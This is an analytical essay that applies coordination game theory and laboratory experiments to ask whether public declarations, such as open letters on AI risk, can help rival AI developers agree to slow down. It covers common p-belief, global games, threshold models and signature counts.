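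In general, suppose that F is a p-evident event with p at least 2/3, that both developers are sure of the danger when F happens, and that each slows whenever it gives F a probability of at least p. Such a developer believes with probability at least 2/3 that the other will slow, so slowing is a best choice for it, whatever the developers do in other circumstances. The email game has no such event. However many messages arrive, one developer is always waiting for a confirmation and is less than 50% sure that its last message got through. Many levels of knowledge therefore can't replace common p-belief. Morris and Shin conclude that players who act in their own interest need common p-belief with a high enough p to coordinate even approximately.

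Racing also remains an equilibrium. A developer that expects the other to race will race, even if it is certain that both have read the letter. Monderer and Samet's approach shows when a well-publicised letter makes a joint slowdown possible, but it gives no reason to think that the developers will choose to slow down.

Lederman is also sceptical of common p-belief. The theorems that make it look important usually assume the players are commonly certain of the payoffs and of each other's rationality. He argues that if people rarely have common certainty, it is odd to assume it when showing that they can do without common knowledge. The worry about payoffs is serious for AI companies. The calculation above assumed that both developers had the payoffs in the first table and knew this. A reader at A who thinks that B may get 5 from racing alone has a reason to doubt B, however public the declaration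 is.

Morris and Shin warn that common p-belief may not be enough when choices come in degrees. In their example, each player picks from a continuous range and wants to be as close as possible to what the others choose, and the best common choice depends on the circumstances. The players can always choose what is best for the group if the circumstances are common knowledge. With only common p-belief, even when p is very close to 1, the only equilibrium has everyone making the same choice whatever the circumstances. Pacing also comes in degrees, so developers that could agree on whether to slow might find it much harder to agree on how far to slow as the evidence changes.

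### Private estimates of the danger

So far we have assumed that the world is either safe or dangerous, but in practice each company has its own estimate of how bad things are. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied games of this kind in 1993 and called them global games. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) summarises the finding that a little noise in what the players see can leave only one stable outcome in a game that had several.

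Let d be the harm a developer does to itself by racing. A racer gets 3 − d if the other developer slows and 2 − d if the other races, while slowing still brings 4 or 0. Slowing is better when 4p > 2 + p − d, so the confidence threshold is (2 − d)/3. The running example has d = 0. Whatever the other developer does, slowing is best if d is above 2 and racing is best if d is below −1, where a negative d means that racing brings extra benefits. Between these values, mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable if the developers have common knowledge of d.

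Suppose each developer sees only a private estimate of d, with a small error, and has little other information. A then thinks B's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. A developer with an estimate below −1 races. A developer with an estimate slightly above −1 thinks there is about a 50% chance that the other developer's estimate is lower and that the other will therefore race. The threshold there is almost 1, so this developer races too. The same reasoning then applies to developers with slightly higher estimates, and racing spreads upward until the threshold falls to 1/2, at d = 1/2. Slowing spreads downward from d = 2 in the same way and stops at the same point.

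This leaves a single outcome, in which each developer races if its estimate is below 1/2 and slows if it is above. At d = 0 both race. Even if their estimates are almost perfect and both know that a joint slowdown would be better, a developer whose estimate is at 1/2 can be no more than about 50% sure that the other will slow. Economists have used the same reasoning to explain currency crises and bank runs, and have tested it in the laboratory.

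A strong public signal can make several outcomes stable again. If a widely read letter gives an estimate of d that both developers trust far more than their own, each knows roughly what the other believes, and a low private estimate is no longer a reason to think the other's may well be lower still. At d = 0.2 this helps, because private estimates alone would have led both developers to race. At d = 1 the threshold is only 1/3 and private estimates alone would have led both to slow, so the public signal brings back the possibility that both race. In this model, publicity helps when the danger is modest but can do harm when the danger is great enough for both developers to slow without it, although organisers of declarations tend to assume that it can only help.

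Which case applies depends on how precise the public signal is compared with the private ones. Morris and Shin list this dependence among the criticisms of global games, along with the difficulty of identifying the noisy signals in real life. For AI, a company's private signal might be the results of tests on its own unreleased models. It is hard to say how precise a one-sentence declaration is by comparison.

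### Giving a public signal too much weight

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin also asked whether people use public information well when they have it. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), they studied people who want their actions to fit the facts and also to match the actions of others. Each person sees one public signal and one private signal. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the importance of matching others. Let α be the precision of the public signal and β that of the private one, where precision means the inverse of the variance of the errors. Someone who cared only about the facts would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, people give it

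α / (α + (1 − r)β)

Whenever r is above 0, people give the public signal more weight than its precision alone would justify, because it also helps them predict what others will do. If the public and private signals are equally precise and r is 3/4, people give the public signal a weight of 80% instead of 50%. If the public signal is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake, and a more precise public signal can leave people worse off on average.

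In their model, making the public signal more precise does harm only in a rather extreme case, when α/β is below (1 − r)(2r − 1). That expression is never more than 1/8, so the public signal must be less than one eighth as precise as people's private information. The model also gives no collective benefit to agreement, because others' losses cancel one person's gain from moving closer to the crowd. The two developers, by contrast, are both better off slowing together than racing together. Relying too heavily on a letter might lead them to misjudge the danger and still help them coordinate.

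A short statement from respected people could still get more weight than it deserves. An executive who privately thinks the experts are exaggerating may plan around their statement anyway because she expects her rivals to. If the experts are wrong, their error affects every company at once.

### Whether the other developer read it, and took it seriously

A letter therefore does not need everybody to read it, or its readers to be certain of one another. With a threshold of 2/3, each developer has to think it at least 67% likely that the other has read the letter and will act on it. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* met the first of these conditions for the three chief executives who signed it, since each could see the others' names on the list and had little reason to doubt that they had read it. If a company's head did not sign, its rivals have to guess whether its leaders have read the statement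 from what they know of those leaders' reading.

Press coverage helps most when each side can see that the other follows the same press. Ten articles in outlets that only A's staff read may add less than one in a newspaper that both boards read every day. Separate briefings for separate groups can leave the original problem in place, because each group can be fully informed and still be unsure what the others know. According to Morris (2000) in *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when more than two players meet publicly but never all together.

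Language differences also make it harder to know who has read and understood a declaration. Almost everyone on the first-day list of *Pacing the Frontier* worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Staff at those companies could see from the list that their counterparts had read the text, but it gave them almost no evidence about developers in China, where many readers would depend on a translation or a news summary. An American executive would have to judge whether a Chinese board had seen the statement, whether the translation made the request for pacing tools look like a request for China to slow down, and whether the board thought Americans had read the same thing.

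Small doubts of this kind add up quickly. Suppose A is 95% sure that B's board has read the letter, and 80% sure that a board that has read it is willing to slow if others do. The chance that B's board has read the letter and is willing to slow is then 76%, which is above the threshold. But B will also want to be confident in A. If A is only 85% sure that a willing board trusts A enough, the figure drops to about 65%, which is below the threshold, and A races.

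Of the three, only the 95% depends mainly on publicity. More coverage could raise it almost to 100%, which would put A at 68%, just above the threshold. Coverage would do much less to reduce the suspicion that B's board read the letter and dismissed it as a publicity exercise. A public reply from B would help more. But if the industry expects every company to reply and B stays silent, A may trust B less than if nobody had expected a reply.

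## Experiments on public messages and coordination

In the running example, a developer slows only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to slow. Nobody can work out from theory alone how much a public message would raise the developer's estimate of that likelihood. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure the effect by having people play coordination games, usually for small sums of money.

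### The butcher and the baker

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, including Steven Pinker, tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from merely shared knowledge in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). Their four experiments had 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes the setting as an online market where each butcher was paired with a baker.

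The baker can make dinner rolls and earn a small profit whatever the butcher does. Hot dog buns earn more, but only if the butcher makes hot dogs, and the butcher will do that only if the day's price is high enough. This is a stag hunt like the one in the developers' first table, except that the price determines whether coordinating is worthwhile. The researchers varied how the two players learned the price. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports the results from a talk Pinker gave in 2016.

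| How the news travels | Bakers who tried to coordinate |
|---|---|
| A messenger tells only the baker | about 10% |
| The messenger tells both, but the butcher does not know that the baker knows | just under half |
| The butcher also knows that the baker knows, but not that the baker knows he knows | just under half |
| A loudspeaker announces the price to everyone | about 90% |

The 10% result is the least informative. A butcher who has not heard the price has no reason to make hot dogs, so the baker can play safe without considering what anyone believes about her. In the middle two rows, both players know the price and lack only knowledge about what the other knows, yet more than half of the bakers still made dinner rolls. If butchers behaved as these bakers did, a baker with the developers' two-thirds threshold should play safe in the middle two cases and coordinate after the loudspeaker.

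The researchers told participants exactly who knew what, which is more than a company usually learns about its rival. Still, a gap of about 40 points between shared and common knowledge is large, and related experiments are consistent with it. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed work on innuendo, bystanders who might help a stranger, charity and moral condemnation, and concluded that people are highly sensitive to the distinction. In another study, volunteers who sang to a panel of judges on a video feed were much more embarrassed if they thought the judges knew that the singer could see them. De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues had run many of the reviewed experiments themselves, so results from other laboratories are especially valuable.

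### Six players and thirty cents

*The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023), from Boston College, reports online experiments with groups of six. Each player had 30 cents and could put all or none of it into a common pot. If enough players contributed, the experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally among all six. Otherwise, the contributors lost their money.

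In the common knowledge condition, players learned how many contributors the group needed, that everyone else had read the same instructions, and that the others knew this too. In the private condition, players learned the number but could not be sure that anyone else had learned it. The first experiment had 2,252 participants and the second had 1,859.

| Contributors needed | Common knowledge | Private knowledge |
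|---|---|---|
| First experiment: 2 of 6 | 78% | 70% |
| First experiment: 4 of 6 | 72% | 72% |
| First experiment: 6 of 6 | 78% | 65% |
| Second experiment: 4 of 6 | 78% | 72% |
| Second experiment: 6 of 6 | 81% | 76% |

Overall, common knowledge raised contributions from 69% to 76% in the first experiment and from 74% to 80% in the second. The effect replicated, but it was far smaller than in the hot dog market. Players in the private condition were probably less pessimistic about coordinating than those in the hot dog market, since they knew only that the others might not have seen the number, and many seem to have assumed that the others had seen it.

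Deutchman also asked players to predict how many of the others would contribute and, in the second experiment, how sure they were. Common knowledge raised their certainty by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Statistically, predictions and certainty each accounted for the whole effect of common knowledge on contributions. This fits the theory that publicity works by raising p, but it does not establish the direction of causation, because people who have already decided to contribute may then convince themselves that others will too.

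The 6-of-6 version is closest to a slowdown that fails if a single developer refuses. If all six players contribute, each gets 60 cents. A player who holds back keeps her 30 cents, so contributing pays only if she is more than 50% sure that all five others will contribute. If each of the others has an independent 78% chance of contributing, the chance that all five do is about 29%. Contributing then earns 17 cents on average, so the players contributed more often than their expected earnings justified. Based on the first experiment's figures, common knowledge would raise the chance that all six contribute from about 8% to 23%, but most groups would still fail.

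### Telling shared knowledge from common knowledge

Participants in these experiments were told in the instructions whether they had common knowledge, but newspaper readers have to judge this for themselves.

De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, asked people to judge what fictional characters were thinking. In one story, the neighbours Edward and Sally are talking in their garden when a car crashes in front of them. In other versions, Sally only hears about the crash by telephone. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts, from "a car crash just happened" to a thought with six nested layers of who knows what.

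When the characters in a story had witnessed the event together, participants rated the simple thought 88 out of 100 and the six-layered one 73, a modest drop given how hard the six-layered sentence is to follow. Because nobody could be expected to follow a thought with eighteen layers, the researchers asked participants which of three commentators was right about it. For public events, 63% sided with the commentator who thought Edward and Sally knew, no matter how many layers were added. In a second study with cartoon videos, 89.5% took the same view of two security guards who saw a spill and saw each other seeing it, compared with 17.5% when neither guard could see the other.

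These results support Pinker's idea that people register something as "out there" without counting layers of belief. The samples were small (60 and 57 people after exclusions), and participants did not have to act on their answers. Participants also tended to credit the characters with too much knowledge in the private cases. Two of the researchers made a similar mistake when designing the study, assuming that one kind of private information supported two layers of belief until the third noticed that it did not.

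Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, found that this kind of mistake can be expensive. In their game, two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, and each knows only her own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they have time to meet for coffee in the canteen. Otherwise, both should go straight to their offices. The players start with $10 and lose some of it each round. A player who is fully confident in her choice loses 1 cent if they meet for coffee, 2 cents if both go to their offices, and $9.21 if they split up.

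Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that she is early enough for coffee, but her colleague may arrive at 9:00 and go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are early enough, but her colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and would then worry that she had arrived at 9:00. The same doubt applies at 8:30 and every earlier time, so it never becomes common knowledge that there is time for coffee. The players can guarantee a match only if both always go to their offices. A fully confident pair that did this for ten rounds would keep $9.80 each.

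The 680 online players kept $2.36 on average, and more than half of them lost everything. They went to the canteen about 90% of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50, and these rates barely changed over the rounds. Almost half of the pairs in which one player arrived at 8:50 went to different places. Another 122 students in Denmark did somewhat better but followed the same pattern. When the researchers asked afterwards what time it would be safe to go to the canteen, fewer than 4% of participants correctly answered that there is no such time. When asked about arriving at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both players were early enough. The researchers acknowledge that many may have meant "common knowledge" in its loose everyday sense.

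In a smaller version with 12 students, the researchers replaced the coffee with numbered cards and coloured stones, and read the rules aloud. The choices were similar to those in the larger version, so the main explanation can't be that players liked coffee or doubted whether the other player had seen the rules.

Even so, the players' choices were reasonable given what everyone else did. At 8:30 the canteen was the right choice, because a colleague who arrived at 8:20 or 8:40 nearly always went there. At 8:50 the two options were about equally good, because a colleague who arrived at 8:40 usually went to the canteen and one who arrived at 9:00 usually did not. Lederman similarly argues that Roman should press his button because he knows that Columba will. But the players were wrong to be certain that a safe cut-off existed. Executives who have read the same letter, and know that their rivals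 have read it, could make the same mistake and be too sure of one another.

The developers in the first table have a safe choice that the colleagues in the canteen game lacked. A developer can guarantee itself 2 by racing, and only one that slows alone gets 0, whereas splitting up hurts both colleagues.

### Advice that everybody hears

A declaration usually recommends something as well as reporting a fact. Economists have studied recommendations in the minimum-effort game, in which each player chooses how much effort to make and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort in the group, so any effort above that minimum is wasted. Safety in an industry can work this way if one careless company can cause a disaster for all of them.

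Groups in these games often settle on low effort. In *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009) had successive generations of players leave advice for the next, and compared advice that was private, almost common knowledge and fully common knowledge. They had hoped that advice would eventually lead players to the outcome best for everyone. Coordination was most likely when the advice was public and players received it in a way that made it common knowledge. A declaration posted on a website is available to anyone, but it may not become common knowledge in the way that a text read aloud to everyone concerned would.

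In a later experiment, reported in *You better play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012), players played a similar game in pairs for thirteen rounds, with a new random partner each round. After a few practice rounds, an outside adviser suggested the choice that was best for both players. Advice helped in every version, even when both players had received it but neither knew whether the other had. But contrary to the researchers' expectations, players coordinated more often when they had second-order knowledge of the advice (each knew that the other knew it) than when it was common knowledge. Publicity may have added less because two people are easier to coordinate than a large group. Still, the experiment counts against the idea that coordination requires full common knowledge.

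In both games, the advice suited everyone who followed it. Kuang et al. (2007) point out that, in standard theory, non-binding public advice works only when it agrees with the players' interests. Evidence from minimum-effort games is therefore relevant to the developers in the first table, but not to those in the second, where racing is better for each developer whatever the other does.

### Public and private estimates

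In the global game described earlier, each developer has its own slightly noisy estimate of the danger. A trusted public estimate can bring back several stable outcomes, so some economists have worried that public information would make behaviour harder to predict.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, gave some groups common information about the state of the game and others private signals, and found only small differences between them. Both kinds of group took the risky joint action when conditions were good enough and played safe otherwise. The cut-offs were close to the theory's prediction in groups with private signals, and shifted towards the outcome that was best for the group when information was common. They were about equally predictable in both cases.

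For the developers, this suggests that a widely trusted estimate of the danger would lead them to slow down at somewhat lower levels of danger than private estimates would. The model's prediction that publicity could bring back mutual racing also seems less worrying, at least in the laboratory. But the shift was small. A public report that moved the cut-off from d = 0.5 to d = 0.4 would not change the behavior of two developers that both estimate d at 0.

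In most such experiments, the players have identical payoffs, unlike rival companies. Heinemann (2024) tested players with unequal payoffs in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* and found that the theory of global games predicted their choices less well than a cruder rule, in which each player treats every possible share of the others cooperating as equally likely and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. With only one rival, this means assuming a 50% chance that it will cooperate.

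Suppose A would get 1 from racing alone and B would get 3, with everything else as in the first table. A's threshold is then 40% and B's is two-thirds. If both follow the crude rule, A slows, B races, and A gets 0. Two companies could therefore read the same letter and draw the same conclusion about the danger, but the one with less to gain from a lead would slow down while the other raced.

### A soap opera in Oaxaca

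People who hear a public broadcast learn both its content and something about their neighbours, and outside the laboratory these two effects are hard to separate. The political scientist Eric Arias found a way to do so in San Bartolomé Quialana, a small indigenous community in Oaxaca, Mexico. Kumar's *How Media Influence Social Norms* recounts that in May and June 2013 Arias worked with a regional organisation to produce an hour-long audio soap opera about violence against women, set in surroundings like the residents' own. Some residents heard it privately and others publicly.

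Arias found no evidence that listening privately changed attitudes, as it should have if the programme worked by persuading individuals. Public transmission increased rejection of violence against women and support for gender equality, which suggests that knowing others were listening mattered. It also made residents more pessimistic about whether violence would decline, which Arias did not expect.

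Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what organisers of declarations hope for, because its message concerned a serious matter on which people might hesitate to speak. But it took place in one culturally homogeneous village, and it measured attitudes rather than later behaviour. The pessimism also complicates the hopeful reading. A developer's p is its estimate of what its rival will do. If a declaration made both developers more worried about the danger but less confident that the other would change course, p could fall.

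### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The most important contrary evidence comes from experiments on climate change. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups play a game in which every member would suffer a disaster unless the group's contributions reached a threshold. Players could first propose a group target and make nonbinding pledges of their own contributions. Groups generally met the threshold when they knew where it was, but when its location was uncertain, they failed and contributed less than they had pledged. In both cases, all the players knew about the danger and could talk about it publicly.

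A simple calculation explains the difference. Suppose ten players face a disaster that would cost each of them 30, and each unit they contribute costs 1. If the threshold for preventing the disaster is 100 units and the group has 99, whoever adds the last unit pays 1 and avoids losing 30. Everyone has a reason to contribute as long as the others do, as in an assurance game.

If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 51 to 150 units, with equal probability, each extra unit within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Giving that unit costs a player 1, but it is worth only 0.3 to her and 3 to the ten players together. She does better by giving nothing even if she is certain that the others will give, so the uncertainty turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

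This is a serious problem for the argument that common knowledge of concern leads to coordination, because AI developers don't know where their threshold is. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* named the danger but not the point at which it begins. The pause letter set the limit at systems more powerful than GPT-4, but a company that did not believe the danger began just above GPT-4 had no reason of its own to stop there. Better evidence about which capabilities are dangerous might therefore help coordination more than another signed statement, because it could change which game the developers are playing.

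Deutchman's first experiment complicates this picture a little. In one condition, players knew that there was a threshold but not what it was, and they knew that nobody else knew it either. They contributed 73% of the time, slightly more often than players who privately knew the number, though the difference was not statistically significant. But these players made a single choice about 30 cents, and they had no range of possible thresholds to help them work out what their contribution was worth. Barrett and Dannenberg's players had to decide how much to give to prevent a disaster, which is much closer to the decision a company would face about how far to slow.

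### From online players to companies

Public announcements would probably help companies coordinate too. Executives who are unsure whether a rival has heard something have the same reason for caution as the baker, and an announcement removes it. The size of the effect is harder to predict, because it was about 40 points in the hot dog market but 6 or 7 points in Deutchman's groups, and both experiments used strangers with very little at stake.

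It is unclear whether people in these games respond to the stakes as the theory assumes. Bolander and colleagues note that attempts to coordinate in the butcher and baker study did not vary with the size of the payoffs, but in Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels' experiment, changes to the payoffs affected behaviour as predicted. A company with billions of dollars at risk will presumably work out what it stands to lose, which makes the second experiment the better guide. Publicity made only a small difference in that experiment.

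Companies also employ lawyers and strategists who can follow a chain of reasoning that an online participant would abandon after two steps. That may not help, because in the email game both developers race if they follow every step. The Danish students who were taking a course on systems of interacting AI agents still relied on a cut-off in the canteen game. They were less likely than the online players to lose all their money, but they had started with three times as much and their money was imaginary.

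The number of developers also matters. Suppose that a public statement made each developer 90% likely to slow, as in the loudspeaker condition, and that a slowdown works only if everyone joins. With four developers, each faces a 73% chance that the other three will all slow, which is above the two-thirds threshold. A fifth developer lowers the chance to 66%, just below the threshold.

Real companies have one advantage over the bakers and the colleagues on the bus in these experiments. They deal with one another for years, and they can ask questions and watch what the others do.

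But experimenters print the payoffs in the instructions, and companies have no such guide to each other's payoffs. The 90% in the hot dog market came from people who knew that their partners would gain by coordinating. A developer can't rule out that its rival has the payoffs in the second table and will race whatever it hears. If A thinks there is a 25% chance of this, and a 90% chance that B will slow otherwise, its overall confidence that B will slow is 67.5%, barely enough for A to slow too. If A raises the 25% to 30%, its confidence falls to 63% and it races. Only evidence about what B wants could lower that 30%, and a signature might not provide it.

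## What a signature tells other people

When the *Statement on AI Risk* appeared in May 2023, Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, described it as a "coming out" for some industry leaders. He thought many people in AI worried in private while even their colleagues believed there were only "a handful of doomers". Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* repeated his remarks and also quoted critics who had read the same list of names and thought the signatories were advertising their products. A rival company reading the list also has to decide whether the signatories are worried or advertising, because only sincere worry would make them more likely to slow down.

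### Private worry and public silence

Hendrycks was describing something close to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group hold a view but think most others do not. He said "many" rather than "most", so whether the term strictly applies depends on how common the worry is. Surveys of AI researchers have tried to measure this.

One way the mistake can arise is through what the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification", in which people misstate their preferences in public to fit what is socially acceptable. If enough people do this, each hears the others and concludes that she is alone in her view. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) gives the example of the late Soviet Union, where many people opposed the regime but believed that others supported it. Silence can mislead people in the same way. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed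 a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reports that Geoffrey Hinton held back from criticising any company while he worked at Google.

Bursztyn and colleagues also tested whether correcting this kind of mistake changes what people do. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, for sessions of 30. The men in each session came from the same area and, on average, knew about half of the others in the room. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session had agreed, even though the researchers rewarded accurate guesses.

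The researchers then told half of the participants the true number. Afterward, each man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Of the men who had not heard the number, 23% chose the app, compared with about 32% of those who had. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives found work.

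In a second experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by telephone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for more money. The company told a random selection of these women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. About 33% of the women who were told this chose the malls, compared with 18% of the others. Nobody announced the figure to all the women together, so the experiment shows that people can act on a corrected belief even when it is not common knowledge.

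These results support Hendrycks's hope that a list of names can free people to speak, but they are less encouraging about a slowdown. A Saudi husband who feared his neighbours' disapproval had less to fear once he knew they agreed with him, and his wife could take a job whether or not the neighbours' wives did. But a developer that slows down is in danger from what its rival does, and the rival may race no matter how worried it is. Even among the Saudi men who learned how many others agreed with them, about two-thirds took the gift card.

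People at AI companies may also have smaller misperceptions to correct. In a further survey, Saudi men who often discussed women working outside the home with friends and relatives made very small errors about what others thought, while those who rarely discussed it made very large ones. Researchers who talk about AI risk every day probably know their own colleagues' views quite well. They may know much less about the views of people at other companies, or of colleagues in departments where nobody raises the subject.

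How specific the question is also matters. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women's work, but the patterns were markedly different for questions about how that work affects the family. Similarly, staff at two AI companies could discover that they agree about taking AI risk seriously and still be wrong about each other's views on a six-month pause.

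### Ten researchers and a list

Some people will sign only if others have signed first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied such decisions, using riots as his main example. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must join before she does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. This signing threshold is separate from the two-thirds confidence threshold in the developers' game.

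Suppose ten researchers at one company privately support a declaration. A researcher with a signing threshold of 0 signs even if no one else has, one with a threshold of 1 signs once one other person has, and so on. The table shows three possible groups.

| Signing thresholds | Average | Final signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
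| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, the researcher with threshold 0 signs first. That is enough for the researcher with threshold 1, their two names bring in the next, and so on until all ten have signed. The middle row differs only in that the researcher who needed one name now needs two, so the list stops at a single name. In the bottom row, the researchers are more willing to sign on average, but no one signs because no one will go first.

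Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general condition that everyone joins only if, for every whole number L from 0 to one less than the group's size, more than L people have a threshold of L or below. The middle row fails at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or below.

An organiser could get the middle group to sign by persuading one of the two researchers with threshold 2 to sign early. The list would then have two names, the other researcher with threshold 2 would sign, and the rest would follow. An organiser could also collect signatures from a few well-known people elsewhere before showing anyone the list. Hinton's name may count for more than one signature, although all signatures count equally in the model. Soon after the 2023 statement appeared, one researcher complained to its organisers that they were publishing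 new names too slowly. He said that academics needed to know who at their own institution had signed, since few of them were likely to work with Hinton.

Granovetter's model may make participation look more fragile than it is, because everyone in it follows their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups whose members sometimes joined a little early or held back a little late. A small amount of this randomness made the group's behaviour easier to predict, though they had expected that it might do the opposite. People who joined before their threshold was met filled gaps that would have stopped a cascade, and sometimes started one when nobody had a threshold of 0. These effects were stronger in larger groups. The result comes from simulations, but it suggests that one missing threshold matters less at a company with thousands of employees than in a group of ten.

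Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". This applies to long lists as well as short ones. The last researcher in the top row signed after seeing nine names, so readers can infer much less about how worried she is than about how worried the first signer is.

### Signing when it costs little

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and it binds nobody. A costly signal is more convincing because an insincere sender would usually be unwilling to give up what it requires. The Saudi researchers used this idea when they made husbands give up a gift card instead of only asking for their opinions.

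The first payoff table shows why a company's statement that it is willing to slow may be weak evidence of its plans. Suppose B has already decided to race. It gets 3 if A slows and 2 if A races, so it gains by making A think that B will slow. A company that really intends to slow wants A to think the same thing. Both kinds of company would therefore sign a non-binding statement if signing had no downside, so the signature alone does not prove that B will slow.

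Individual employees may risk more, since a public signature can annoy an employer. On the first-day list of *Pacing the Frontier*, 867 people gave their names and 267 did not. Some of the 267 may have feared consequences at work, and others may just have wanted privacy. But OpenAI and Anthropic had made signing safer by endorsing the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. An Anthropic employee who privately disagreed could even have felt some pressure to sign, which would be preference falsification in the opposite direction.

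Critics of these declarations usually suspect a commercial motive. In 2023 Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and thought it drew attention away from present harms. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff said the executives were in effect saying "hold me back!" and called this a form of bluffing, but he wrote in an email to Popular Science that most of them meant well.

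Another suspicion is regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. In the AI Now Institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*, executive director Amba Kak warned that if industry sets the tone, the resulting regulation will further entrench its interests. She was talking about a 2023 government summit, but The AI Daily Brief listed regulatory capture among the early criticisms of *Pacing the Frontier*, along with virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could in theory stop itself.

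The last complaint is unfair to a company in either of the developers' games, because a company that stops alone gets 0. The charge of capture is harder to dismiss. A company can sincerely fear an accident and also welcome rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to meet. One signatory, Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, described his endorsement as conflicted because he firmly opposed regulatory capture.

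Mistaken suspicion can also do harm. If A believes that B signed for publicity, A won't raise its estimate of B's willingness, even if B is sincere. Mixed messages from a company's leaders make this more likely. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Sam Altman of OpenAI as trying to occupy both sides of the dispute over openness and control. On the day that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was presenting widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. A competitor trying to predict what Meta would do had good reason to give Zuckerberg's position more weight than Zhao's signature.

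Companies could show their sincerity more convincingly by doing something that an insincere company would avoid. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI proposed in his comment that the US start with stronger transparency about how companies train frontier models and use them internally. Unlike a signature, that transparency would expose a company that was racing in secret.

### Names that are missing

Readers notice who has not signed, and organisers encourage them to. Fortune noted that Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and everyone at Meta were absent from the 2023 extinction statement, and that a press release had drawn attention to this. But Musk had signed the much more demanding pause letter two months earlier, so his absence probably doesn't reflect a lack of concern about AI.

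Altman did the opposite. He did not sign the pause letter, complaining that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but then signed the extinction statement, which has even less technical nuance but does not call for a pause. Futurism's *Steves Unite* found that Altman, Amodei and Musk had not signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Nine months later Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*. These choices depended at least partly on what each text requested, so it is hard to rank how worried the three men are by counting their signatures.

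A company can also have its own reasons for not signing. In July 2026 other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The blogger Willison observed that Anthropic's name was notably absent. Three days later Anthropic published its own position, denying that it had ever advocated a ban on such models. Anyone who had taken the missing signature as support for a ban would have been wrong, by Anthropic's account.

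Most people missing from a list of signatories are not famous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced Andrew Trask's count of signatures to *Pacing the Frontier* on the evening of its first day.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Employees | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

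The employee numbers come from LinkedIn and are rough. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi pointed out that a much larger share of the best-known people signed. Willison later found 1,324 signatories, 17% more than the 1,134 on the first day's list, which is too small an increase to suggest a cascade through the remaining staff.

The 96% of employees who did not sign did not necessarily disagree with the statement. Some had not heard of it, some were waiting for more colleagues to sign, and some must have been against it. The count doesn't show how large each group is. So a rival trying to judge whether a company's staff would support a slowdown learns that at least several hundred of them would sign a request for preparation, but learns very little about the rest.

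### No probability next to the name

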